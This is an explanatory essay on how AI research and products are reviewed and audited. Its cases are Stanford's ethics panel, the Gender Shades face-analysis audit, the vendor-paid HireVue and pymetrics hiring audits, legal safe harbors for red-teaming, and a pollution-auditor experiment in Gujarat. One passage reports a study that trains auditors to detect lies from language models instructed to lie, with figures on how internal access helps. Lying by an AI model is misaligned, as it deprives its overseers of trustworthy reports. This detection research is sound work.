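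The European Union's Horizon 2020 research programme had already linked ethics review to funding on a larger scale. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* reports that every proposal in line for funding went through an ethics procedure. Applicants filled in a checklist, and at least two external experts screened the projects that needed further review. Those experts were more independent than Stanford's panel, whose members work at the same university as the applicants.

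### Conference review comes after the work

Many AI researchers first encounter ethics review when they submit a finished paper. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, began requiring papers to include a "broader impact" section. According to *Atomist or holist?*, technical reviewers flagged papers that seemed problematic, and ethics experts then examined them. *Responsible AI Research Needs Impact Statements Too* (2023) reports that NeurIPS later replaced the section with a detailed checklist. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025) cites earlier studies that found researchers often skip such statements or treat them as a formality, and that those who do write them tend to stress the benefits.

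The NeurIPS checklist asks about risks to participants and IRB approval. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), the researchers answered "N/A", explaining that they had hired people to rate texts and that their institution's guidelines did not require IRB review for this work. They may well be right, but on this item NeurIPS relies on IRBs' existing rules about what needs review. USENIX Security, a computer security conference, is stricter. Its guidelines, quoted in *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024), warn authors that the conference's reviewers may have further concerns about work that an IRB has approved.

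By the time a paper reaches a conference, its authors have collected the data and trained the model. The conference can demand another paragraph or reject the paper, but the authors can publish it elsewhere. Unlike Stanford's panel, though, conference reviewers can examine finished work, which may have problems that nobody foresaw in the plan, and they see papers from companies that never apply for a university grant.

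### The leverage ends when the money goes out

Because HAI controls the money, the ESR reaches every team that HAI wants to fund, including researchers who would never volunteer for an ethics discussion, while their plans are still easy to change. One engineer recalled that the prospect of the panel made the team "spend two hours" thinking up bad uses of its technology, to avoid embarrassment. The ESR supported every proposal in its first year, so having to answer questions before receiving funding seems to have mattered more than any real risk of refusal.

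Researchers disagreed about whether the ESR should have more power. Eleven of the 16 interviewees thought, to varying degrees, that it should be able to reject an especially troubling proposal, though five of them wanted a proper exchange first. Engineers were warier, and one feared that funders would end up adding a score for social good to the score for scientific merit. A medical researcher pointed out that an IRB faces serious consequences for approving too many harmful experiments, while the ESR would not. That is a good argument against giving the ESR a veto until it has to answer for its mistakes. Bernstein and colleagues respond to the charge that the ESR threatens academic freedom by saying that researchers can look for funding elsewhere, but this also means that a team with other money can avoid the review entirely.

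After HAI pays, the ESR has much less influence than an IRB, which must normally re-examine riskier studies at least once a year and can suspend them. The founders planned to revisit each team's commitments through its annual grant report. But in its 2026 call, Stanford HAI asks for a final report on findings, impact, future plans and publications, and doesn't mention the team's commitments to the panel. The panel might therefore never find out if the tutoring team dropped the teacher from its design.

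Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019) argue in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* that a review held only before research begins can become a "tick box" exercise, and they propose a second review afterwards. HAI could do this with fairly little extra work by holding back the last part of a grant until the team shows that it kept its commitments, or by asking researchers about past commitments when they apply again. Neither measure would bind a company that uses the published method to build the product the researchers had promised to avoid.

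## Gender Shades: an audit without the companies' permission

Stanford's panel could question only researchers who wanted its funder's money. An outsider without that leverage can still test a product that anyone can use. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested face-analysis software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. None had commissioned the audit, although Gebru worked at Microsoft's research arm. The auditors set their own criteria and, like any customer, saw only the software's answer for each photograph.

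### The faces and the error rates

The software guessed whether a face was male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru wanted to know whether it made more mistakes for some groups, particularly darker-skinned women. The companies' documentation gave no accuracy figures on the usual test datasets, and those datasets would have been a poor guide anyway. In one released by the US government, darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of the people, so a program could have misclassified all of them and still scored above 95%.

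The two researchers therefore built a new dataset from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden because their parliaments had many women and their populations are near opposite ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point medical scale, and the researchers counted the three lightest types as "lighter" and the rest as "darker". They labelled people as men or women from names, titles and appearance, using only two categories because the software did.

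They ran the tests in April and May 2017. The table gives the share of faces in each group that the software misclassified.

| System | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the dataset but accounted for at least 61% of each system's errors. Worse photographs from some African parliaments could have explained this. Buolamwini and Gebru checked by looking at South Africa alone, whose portraits were consistent and included both lighter- and darker-skinned people. There, Microsoft's system misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women and made no errors on anyone else.

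The study could not establish whether the errors were caused by skin colour itself or by something correlated with it, such as hairstyles that were rare in the training data. It also tested only how well software guessed a person's sex, which is a different task from matching a suspect's face to a police database.

### The retest

The auditors sent the companies a draft in December 2017, with the company names removed, and published the names in February 2018. IBM released a new version within 66 days of receiving the draft, and Microsoft and Face++ took about 190 days. In August 2018 researchers repeated the test and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named. They published the results in 2019.

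| System | Named in the first study | Error on darker women, 2017 | Error on darker women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

These results suggest that being named made companies act, but the comparison was far from a controlled experiment. The companies were not randomly assigned to the two groups. Nobody measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved just as fast from a worse start. Kairos had also responded publicly to the first study, so the publicity had reached it too. With five companies, one firm's ordinary product schedule could change the result. Still, it is hard to believe that the audit had no effect, given how quickly the three updates came and that the largest gains were for darker-skinned women. IBM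 and Microsoft both mentioned the study when they announced their new versions.

The companies could also have tuned their software to this kind of portrait, because the study explained how to rebuild the dataset, which they did not have. IBM built its own version and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while the outside auditors measured 17%. IBM's figure was lower because it counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident. If the auditors had not repeated their own test, the public would have had only IBM's figure.

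### Publicity as a sanction

Buolamwini and Gebru's findings could embarrass a company in front of its customers, even though the two researchers had no power to fine it. They named three rivals at once, which gave each company a reason not to be the last to improve. The fault was also easy to state in one number and turned out to be possible to reduce within months.

Publicity works less well when one of these conditions is missing. A company with few competitors, or with customers who don't care about the fault, has little to lose. Amazon defended face recognition in general terms after the American Civil Liberties Union tested its service. A company may also fix only what the auditor measured. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested how well 189 face recognition algorithms matched pairs of photographs, and found that many wrongly matched African American and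 Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones.

Making face recognition more accurate may create new problems. IBM assembled a more diverse set of faces from pictures that people had posted on Flickr, a photo-sharing site, without asking them about this use. A more accurate program is also more useful for surveillance, which some critics opposed however well it worked. In June 2020, IBM left the face recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product, and Microsoft said it would not sell to the police without a federal law. Those decisions followed mass protests against racism, so the audit was only part of the reason for them.

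### How many cases an audit needs

An outsider who finds a difference between two groups must show that it is more than chance. Cen and Alur suggest treating an audit as a hypothesis test, with a legal presumption serving as the starting assumption. If the law presumes that a system is fair, the auditor must produce enough evidence to overturn that presumption.

Suppose a hiring program really moves forward 50% of men and 40% of women. The impact ratio is 0.8, right at the edge of the four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb that treats anything lower as a sign of adverse impact. The auditor wants at most a 5% chance of raising a false alarm about a fair program (the significance level), and an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size (the power). The standard formula for the number of cases per group is:

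n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.45 × 0.55) + 0.842 × √(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6)]² ÷ (0.5 − 0.4)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, the 0.842 from the 80% power, and 0.45 is the average of the two rates. The result is just over 387, so the auditor needs 388 men and 388 women. Halving the gap to five points roughly quadruples the requirement, to 1,565 per group. With 100 per group, the auditor would miss the ten-point gap about seven times in ten, so "no significant difference" in a small audit is weak evidence of fairness. About 270 darker-skinned women were enough for Buolamwini and Gebru because the gaps they found were so large.

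An auditor can often save effort by changing only one detail of a case. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) took 801 real applications for teaching jobs and made eight versions of each, with names and pronouns that suggested different races and sexes. Most of the eight language models they tested gave moderately higher scores to women and to minority applicants. However, a program that deletes names before scoring would pass this test even if it penalised a group through other clues in the CV.

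### An outside audit of AI agents

Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, looked for bias in everyday decisions as well as in hiring. They paired activities from a survey of how Americans spend their time with race, gender identity or political ideology, making 804 pairings. For each pairing, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote a short scenario with two reasonable choices, such as giving a feverish child medicine or calling a nurse. The model then played 20 invented people from each group and made the choice as each of them.

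The researchers kept 506 cases in which the groups' choices differed significantly. In 20 cases that offered a formal and an informal way to deal with someone, Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose the formal one 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for White, Black and Asian characters.

The 506 cases do not mean that the model is biased in 63% of everyday decisions, because the researchers were searching for bias. When a scenario showed none, they could have the model write another, up to three times. With four attempts at the 5% level, an unbiased model would have roughly a 19% chance of failing at least once, which would produce about 150 false alarms in 804 pairings. Chance could therefore explain some of the cases, but not most of them.

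The team also asked 500 people to compare pairs of cases and choose which one more urgently needed review. Participants prioritised cases with high stakes and cases in which every member of a group made the same choice, and paid less attention to the size of the gap. Some let stereotypes pass because they found them believable. When female characters were quicker to set off an outdoor siren at the sight of a stranger, one participant objected to the portrayal and another called it realistic. It is harder to embarrass a company with these results than with misread faces, because the characters' choices have no right answer.

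### What an outsider cannot learn

Buolamwini and Gebru had only black-box access, so they could show that the software failed but not why. They did not know which faces the companies had trained it on, and two of the three systems gave no confidence scores. The later researchers could not tell exactly what the companies had changed. An outsider also cannot see which customers use a product, how many people its errors affect, or whether managers already knew.

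Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured what more access would add. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors on three tasks, and varied how much of a system each auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how large the auditor was. They used the auditor's size to represent computing power.

The first was to estimate the gap between a program's average predictions for two groups. Across 1,650 small programs, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 generally cut the average error of the estimate by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditor had enough computing power. Seeing the program's internal calculations cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03, which makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs.

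In the second task, a dishonest company sometimes answered a query with the program's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only the final yes-or-no answer scored 0.50, no better than guessing, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Neither more queries nor more computing power helped. On average, the auditor's score rose by 0.08 when the auditor could also see the program's raw numerical output, and by about another 0.11 when the auditor could see its internal layers too.

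The third task was to detect lies told by four large language models. Auditors with 3,000 replies but no view of the models' internals scored 0.90 on average. Those with only 100 replies and one internal layer scored 0.92, and those with 3,000 replies and one layer scored 0.98. Auditors with full access and the most data scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on, but only 0.67 on new kinds.

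Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules should set access, data and computing power together, according to what the audit is for. That seems right, although the exact figures may not carry over to real audits, because the first two tasks used tiny programs and in the third the researchers had told the models to lie. The experiment also left out a defence that uninvited auditors have against doctored answers. A company can't easily prepare special answers for an auditor it mistakes for an ordinary customer.

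### The legal risk of testing uninvited

Posing as an ordinary customer can break a company's terms of service, especially if the auditor invents job applicants or tries to provoke harmful answers. The most immediate risk is losing the account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had helped show that its image generator produced what he or she called visual plagiarism. This evidence comes from researchers who want protection for their own work, but it also leaves out anyone who was too worried to start.

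In the United States, auditors long feared prosecution as well. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act penalises people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorised access, and the government had read it to cover breaches of a website's terms. ACLU of D.C.'s *Sandvig v. Barr* describes a lawsuit by researchers who wanted to use fictitious accounts to test job sites for discrimination. In 2020 a federal judge ruled that breaking a consumer website's terms was not by itself a crime under the Act.

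The Supreme Court narrowed the Act nationwide in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a case about a police sergeant who had searched a police database for an improper purpose. The court held that people do not violate the Act merely by misusing information they are entitled to access. The researchers' lawyers treated this as confirmation of their victory, but Ohm points out in *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* that the court left open whether a contract or policy can put part of a computer off limits. Ohm expects that terms of service alone will rarely be enough. A letter ordering a particular auditor to stop might be enough, so continuing after receiving one is riskier.

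Official assurances mainly cover security research. In 2022 the Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge people who test for a "security flaw or vulnerability" in good faith. That phrase does not obviously cover racial bias in a hiring program. Copyright law also restricts breaking digital locks. Alger reports in Security Magazine that a later ruling granted AI researchers no exemption, although the accompanying recommendations said common techniques did not violate the law.

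Longpre and colleagues propose that companies promise a "safe harbor" in two parts. The legal part would rule out lawsuits against researchers who act in good faith, protect users' privacy and report faults promptly, usually waiting 90 days before publishing sensitive details. The technical part would protect researchers' accounts and offer an appeal if the company suspended one by mistake. To deal with criminals who claim to be researchers, people would be judged on what they did, and universities could vouch for researchers and answer for any misuse. A company's promise could not prevent a criminal prosecution, however, and Brundage and colleagues want legislation to protect researchers too, without giving them blanket immunity.

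Some companies have begun to offer such promises. OpenAI extended its existing protection to some safety research after seeing a draft of the proposal. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting software flaws, launched a standard commitment for AI testing. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, companies that adopt it agree not to sue over authorised research and to support researchers if others sue them. Adoption is voluntary, so companies with the most to hide can decline.

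The EU's Digital Services Act goes further by giving some researchers a right to data. Cen and Alur note that this lets researchers investigate problems that regulators may not have considered. Researchers apply through a national regulator, and the right covers only platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Anyone testing a small vendor's hiring software still has to do it from outside or persuade the vendor to cooperate.

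## HireVue and pymetrics: audits paid for by the vendor

In 2020 two American vendors of hiring software let outsiders audit their products. HireVue hired a consultancy, and pymetrics funded a team of computer scientists at Northeastern University. Neither was a third-party audit under the strict definition in *Going pro?*, because the auditors had contracts with the companies they audited. Both vendors helped decide what the auditors would examine, and both got a favourable result.

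### What HireVue asked for

HireVue's software scored job applicants on recorded webcam answers and games. EPIC's *In re HireVue* describes a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission that accused the company of using secret algorithms and falsely denying that it used facial recognition. HireVue then hired ORCAA, a consultancy led by Cathy O'Neil, who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*, a well-known book on harmful algorithms.

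ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers one use of HireVue's software, ready-made assessments for graduates and other early-career applicants. The software scored each applicant on eight qualities, such as adaptability and problem solving, and ranked them. The highest-ranked applicants went on to an in-person interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a human reviewer looked at the rest. ORCAA did not examine the custom assessments that HireVue built to predict a particular client's sales figures or staff turnover. HireVue chose which use to audit, though ORCAA had encouraged it to pick a difficult one.

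In April and May 2020 ORCAA read HireVue's documents and asked HireVue staff, a client, an AI fairness researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates how the software could fail them. ORCAA and HireVue then put the concerns in a grid and agreed on the most pressing ones. This resembles an impact assessment more than an audit with a pass mark, and ORCAA itself called it "an extended conversation". Its report gives no impact ratio for any HireVue model and describes no test that ORCAA ran on the software. The report states in brackets ("they do") that the models accurately predicted the scores trained human reviewers would have given, but offers nothing more on this point.

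The conversation did turn up a problem with how HireVue's software handled videos that contained too little to analyse. The software sent these videos, about 5% of the total, to a human to score, and the rate differed between ethnic groups. HireVue found that minority candidates more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know". It then let the algorithm score those answers, which closed the gap in how often each group went to a human. ORCAA does not report whether these applicants then did better or worse.

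ORCAA listed 20 steps that addressed people's concerns. HireVue had taken or begun six of them before the audit and had completed four since, and the other ten were in progress or planned. ORCAA took HireVue's word for the status of these steps and for its data security. ORCAA said data security was outside its expertise, so the report in effect gives no opinion on it.

HireVue's decision to drop facial analysis made the news, but the audit had little to do with it. HireVue says it had already removed the feature from new assessments early in 2020.

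### How HireVue described the result

ORCAA's main finding was that "the assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". HireVue's *Industry leadership* begins the quotation with "The HireVue assessments", which could easily mean all of them. HireVue also wrote that ORCAA had audited a "representative" assessment, but ORCAA had written that the case was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business overall.

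HireVue may have meant only that it had built the assessment by its usual methods. But an employer considering a custom assessment would have found the company's wording more reassuring than ORCAA's. SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* repeated HireVue's word "representative", though it added that the audit was not comprehensive.

Appel (2021), in *ORCAA's audit of HireVue is live*, told readers that they could download the report from HireVue. Most audited parties allow less, but the report is an eight-page description, dated about seven months after the fieldwork, that leaves out the completed grid. An outsider can see which concerns ORCAA and HireVue put first but not how they weighed those concerns against the others.

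Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) suggested that public relations might have been part of the motive. ORCAA ended its report by praising HireVue, its client, writing that commissioning a voluntary audit was to the company's credit and showed that it cared about fairness. Job applicants learn nothing about the software from this praise, whatever HireVue's motives were.

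### What pymetrics and its auditors agreed

The second vendor, pymetrics, screened applicants with twelve short computer games. A client first asked its best employees in a job, typically 50 to 100 people, to play the games. Pymetrics then trained a model to distinguish their play from that of a sample of other players, and recommended applicants who played like the employees. If the employees were mostly white men, the model could favour white men.

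To prevent this, pymetrics said it tested every model on players who had stated their sex and race, and released only models that met the four-fifths rule. To check that claim, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues divided it into five questions in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*.

| Question | What the auditors did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code apply the four-fifths rule as described? | Read the source code | Yes, for two sexes and five racial or ethnic groups |
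| Does a model use sex or race as an input? | Traced the data used in training | No, only the bias test uses them |
| Could a client trick the system into producing a biased model? | Fed it doctored employee data | Every attempt failed |
| Could pymetrics staff release a biased model? | Reviewed the release procedure | The software would not stop them, but a second person checks each model |
| Does the way pymetrics fills gaps in its data distort the bias test? | Tried six other methods | Not enough to change the result |

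The auditors had far more than black-box access. They read internal manuals and the source code, and received the working files from seven completed projects, including the full data for one. But pymetrics supplied all of it on a virtual machine it had set up, and drew the sample of projects itself. The auditors watched an employee build and release a model to confirm that the company used the code they had read. Otherwise they assumed that pymetrics was acting in good faith, which in Brundage and colleagues' scheme would put the audit no higher than level 2.

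### The money and the safeguards

Northeastern University's *University-Industry Sponsored Research Agreement* set the price of the pymetrics audit at $104,465, in three instalments. The money went to the university as a grant, and pymetrics could not edit the findings. The company had 30 days to read a draft, ask for the removal of trade secrets and start fixing any faults. The auditors would record those fixes in their report. Wilson published the contract and budget, but ORCAA's report does not disclose the firm's fee or contract.

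The published contract also shows that the payment safeguard was a little weaker than it sounds. The auditors' summary describes the payments as "up-front", but the last instalment was due up to 30 days after the project ended. The auditors could still hope for more work from pymetrics, but they received all the money before delivering their findings, so the company could not withhold payment over a bad result.

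The auditors also write that they kept their tests secret from pymetrics. But the contract had already mentioned synthetic training data made up entirely, or 90%, of white men, and one of their attacks used doctored data of this kind. The test was therefore not a surprise to pymetrics, though knowing about it in advance would not have helped the company much if its code was sound.

In *Algorithm Audits*, Wilson reports also signing a promise not to work for any competitor of pymetrics. The promise protected the company's secrets rather than the audit's independence.

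### A detail that the published paper left out

The most searching part of the audit concerned missing data. When players skipped a game or abandoned it halfway, pymetrics filled each gap with the median value for all players. Wilson and colleagues found that Black players had more gaps than other groups, so more of their data was estimated. The estimates were also poor. When the auditors deleted known values and tried seven ways to restore them, the company's method was the least accurate.

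This could have made a biased model look fair, so the auditors repeated the bias test on one client's model with each of the other methods of filling gaps. The model still passed at the cut-offs pymetrics used. The auditors then trained new models. The one built with the most accurate method had a clearly better impact ratio at a strict cut-off, but it identified only 68% of the client's chosen employees, compared with 75% for the original.

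*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, the academic paper on the audit, does not mention this trade-off. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues write that they could not find another model that "outperformed" the original on fairness or predictive performance, and they omit the results "for brevity". Perhaps they meant that no model was better on both. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, although a footnote says that the company's staff did not write or alter the audit's methods or results. There is no evidence that pymetrics staff influenced the sentence about other models. But the report that the auditors wrote alone gives a fuller account, which is a good reason to insist that auditors publish their own report.

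### What the negotiated scope left out

Before the audit began, the auditors agreed not to question the four-fifths rule, the racial and gender categories, or the decision to test models only after training them. They also agreed not to look at combinations of race and gender, such as Black women, where Buolamwini and Gebru had found the worst errors in face-analysis software.

Suppose that 100 White men, 100 White women, 100 Black men and 100 Black women apply for a job, and a model advances 55 people from each of the first three groups but only 38 Black women. The selection rate is 55% for men and 46.5% for women, an impact ratio of 0.85. The rates are also 55% for White applicants and 46.5% for Black applicants, so that ratio is the same. The model passes the separate tests for sex and race, even though Black women's selection rate is only 0.69 of everyone else's.

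The company had a reason for this limit. According to Wilson and colleagues, pymetrics was interested in studying combinations of race and gender, but regulators did not recognise them, and choosing a less accurate model to meet a standard the law did not require might have led to a legal dispute. That risk explains why a cautious company would not change its models, but not why an auditor could not calculate and report the ratios.

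The audit also covered only the standard product. Clients could ask for different games, different groups or a different definition of fairness, and the auditors made no claims about those versions. One of the seven projects they received had an extensively altered bias test.

### Why a faithful tool may still pick the wrong people

Suppose a vendor sells a program that chooses applicants by lottery and advertises it as treating all groups alike. An auditor could read the code, confirm that the draw was random and find impact ratios close to 1 in any large sample. The program would pass the audit even though it was useless for finding good workers.

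The fairness results in the pymetrics audit could not have distinguished such a program from a good one. Wilson and colleagues did not investigate whether the games measured human abilities or whether those abilities mattered at work, and as computer scientists they did not consider themselves qualified to. They report that the client's model was right 72% of the time, but this measures how well it separated the client's chosen employees from other players. If a manager had picked the wrong people as top performers, the model would have found more people like them.

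HireVue's audit had a similar gap. ORCAA considered whether the software agreed with trained human reviewers about qualities such as adaptability. If the reviewers mistook confidence for competence, software that agreed with them would make the same error. ORCAA's audit was not meant to cover everything, since HireVue (2021) published a separate audit, by another auditor, of the psychology behind its assessments. Readers could still take the phrase "work as advertised" to mean that ORCAA's audit did cover everything.

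A better test would be to score a group of applicants, hire without looking at the scores, and compare the scores with job performance a year later. Studying only the people a tool recommended is weaker because it doesn't show how the rejected applicants would have done. pymetrics tracked some hires and gave the auditors a confidential presentation on whether its games measured what they were meant to. The auditors urged the company to publish the results.

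### The charge of audit-washing

Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu argue in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, a 2022 paper from the German Marshall Fund think tank, that inadequate audits, or audits without clear standards, give false assurance that a company is complying with norms and laws. The company can then claim credit without doing the work, as in greenwashing. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* similarly concludes from early public audits of hiring tools that audits will not produce accountability without specific standards and a regulator to enforce them.

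Wilson and colleagues defend what they call a "cooperative audit". An outsider could not have read the code, tried to trick the training process or seen the release checklist without the company's consent. Vendors fear that competitors will copy their products, and a confidentiality agreement lets experts examine them without that risk. The auditors also argue that if only unpaid audits counted as objective, few people could afford to do them, and graduate students would end up working for nothing.

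This is a good defence of cooperating with the vendor and accepting its money, but a weaker defence of the agreed limits, since an auditor can criticise the four-fifths rule without the permission needed to read the vendor's code. The vendor can influence which questions the auditor examines because it can refuse access, and only a law or a determined auditor can end that influence.

The charge of audit-washing seems unfair to the pymetrics audit. The auditors tested a clear claim, tried to disprove it and described at length what they had left out. The charge fits HireVue better, because the company's publicity blurred limits that its auditor had stated plainly. Both vendors volunteered, though. Wilson and colleagues attribute much of their audit's success to pymetrics having already documented practices that an outsider could evaluate. A vendor that expected to fail would probably not have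 volunteered, so these two results are very weak evidence about the rest of the industry.

### A Deaf applicant at Intuit

In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union and its partners filed a complaint against HireVue and Intuit, a financial software company, with Colorado's civil rights agency and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. The complaint was on behalf of a Deaf Indigenous Intuit employee who had sought a promotion. According to the complaint, Intuit refused to provide human captioning for her HireVue video interview, then rejected her and advised her to practise "active listening". Both companies denied wrongdoing, and HireVue said Intuit had not used its AI assessment for the job.

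The complaint contains allegations, not findings. Federal law generally keeps such charges confidential while the commission investigates, so the public may not learn the outcome unless the case goes to court or a party discloses it.

ORCAA's favourable opinion of 2020 could be correct even if every allegation is true. ORCAA examined assessments for early-career hires, not promotions. HireVue routinely tested scores for differences by race, ethnicity, gender and age, but seldom had data on disability. It had compared native with non-native English speakers, but ORCAA mentions no test on Deaf speakers. The employer made the decisions about captions, and ORCAA was not auditing the employer. The pymetrics audit would have been no better at finding such a problem, because it did not cover disability and none of its five racial or ethnic groups was Native American.

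Some Deaf applicants would not appear in HireVue's scores. HireVue says that some employers let candidates answer in sign language, but that these interviews are not scored. An auditor who compared scores might therefore find no gap, no matter how those candidates fared. To investigate the complaint, an auditor would have to follow applicants through Intuit's whole interview process, starting with what happens when one of them asks for captions.

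## An experiment on who chooses and pays the auditor

HireVue and pymetrics each chose and paid the outsiders who examined their software. Both results were favourable, but nobody knows whether an auditor with no tie to the vendor would have been stricter. Economists have measured this difference in pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat in which about half the factories lost the right to choose and pay their auditor.

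### How an auditor becomes lenient

An auditor can favour a client without inventing anything, because most audit criteria leave room for judgement. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. Suppose ten auditors are all honest, but some read the criteria more strictly than others. Companies will tend to rehire the auditors who passed them, so after a few years the lenient auditors will have most of the work. Similarly, car owners are less likely to return to an emissions testing station that has given them a bad result.

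Inspectors were also more lenient with factories they had inspected before, across nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers. The hope of selling other services can also make auditors lenient. Arthur Andersen earned both audit and consulting fees from the energy company Enron, which overstated its profits by $1.5 billion.

The same incentives can lead to outright lying. In an earlier draft of the Gujarat paper, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2012) model a factory that pollutes above the legal limit. It can clean up, pay a fine or buy a false report. The extra fee that an auditor needs for a false report, compared with an honest one, is:

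qV − ΔV

V is the value of future business to an auditor with a reputation for leniency, and ΔV is the part of V that comes from that reputation. The regulator discovers the lie with probability q and bars the auditor, who then loses all of V.

If future business is worth 100,000 rupees to an honest auditor and 130,000 to a lenient one, ΔV is 30,000. At a 5% chance of discovery, the auditor would expect to lose 6,500 rupees by lying and gain 30,000. The extra fee would then be negative, so the auditor would lie for less than it would charge for an honest report. At a 30% chance of discovery, the factory would have to pay 9,000 rupees extra, and might prefer to clean up. A regulator can discourage lying by checking auditors more often or by making a reputation for leniency worth less.

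### The safeguards Gujarat already had

Gujarat's High Court introduced the audits in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. Each year, a factory with a high potential for pollution had to hire an auditor, who visited three times, took samples and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The Board could close a factory that broke the rules.

The system had several safeguards that many AI audits lack. The Board certified audit teams for two years at a time and allowed each team at most 15 factories a year. An audit firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

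The prices suggest that many audits were not genuine. Duflo and colleagues estimated that a thorough audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of factory in their study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Factories reported paying about 24,000 on average, and people in the industry said that a report could cost as little as 10,000. Many of the most reputable auditors had cut back or closed their audit business to focus on consulting.

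### What the researchers changed

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly put 49% of them under new rules for the audit years 2009 and 2010, while the rest continued to hire their own auditors. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central pool of money paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees (about $1,000), whatever the report said.
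- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The factories faced no penalty for the repeat measurements, because the Board saw them only in summaries of each auditor's accuracy. Near the end of the second year, the researchers also repeated measurements at some factories that had hired their own auditors. They then measured pollution in both groups between April and July 2011.

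### More honest reports and less pollution

Auditors the factories had hired tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Their reports were 29 percentage points more likely than the repeat measurements to show that a factory complied. The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by 23 points, or about 80%.

Of the 34 auditors who worked in the second year, 15 audited factories in both groups, and these auditors reported more truthfully when the factory was not their client. The difference between the groups therefore did not arise simply because the researchers had found more honest auditors.

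The factories then polluted less. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the research network to which the four economists belong, reports a 28% reduction and attributes it mainly to the worst polluters. For water pollution, Duflo and colleagues found reductions only at the very high levels likely to bring a costly penalty. The Board had imposed such penalties in the year before the study, cutting off the utilities of about a tenth of the factories. If the Board had been known to ignore bad reports, honest auditors might have had little effect on pollution.

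### Which change made the difference?

The experiment measured only the combined effect of randomly assigning auditors, paying them centrally and repeating measurements, because all three applied to every factory under the new rules. Fear of a second measurement might account for most of that effect, and auditors hired by factories might also have been honest if somebody had checked them.

The fee is a further complication, because 45,000 rupees was nearly twice what factories usually paid. Duflo and colleagues argue that a higher fee alone would not have been enough, since an auditor could have taken it and still skipped the work. They also found that false reports remained more common for pollutants with heavier expected penalties, which is hard to explain by laziness.

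Only the pay for accuracy started at a different time. The researchers conclude that it made reports more truthful, but it began at the same time for all the auditors under the new rules. Some of them might have improved in their second year anyway. To separate the four changes properly, researchers would have to test each one alone and in combination, which would take many more factories.

The model suggests that the changes make each other more effective. With the invented figures above, a fixed fee stops the factory from paying the auditor to lie, but an auditor who wants lenient work elsewhere would still gain by lying unless the chance of discovery were above 23%. If a lottery assigned every audit in the market, a reputation for leniency would bring in no clients, and even occasional checks could be enough to deter lying.

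Gujarat moved in that direction in 2015, when the Board introduced statewide software that assigns auditors at random, and factories pay a fixed price. J-PAL does not say whether the repeat measurements and the pay for accuracy continued.

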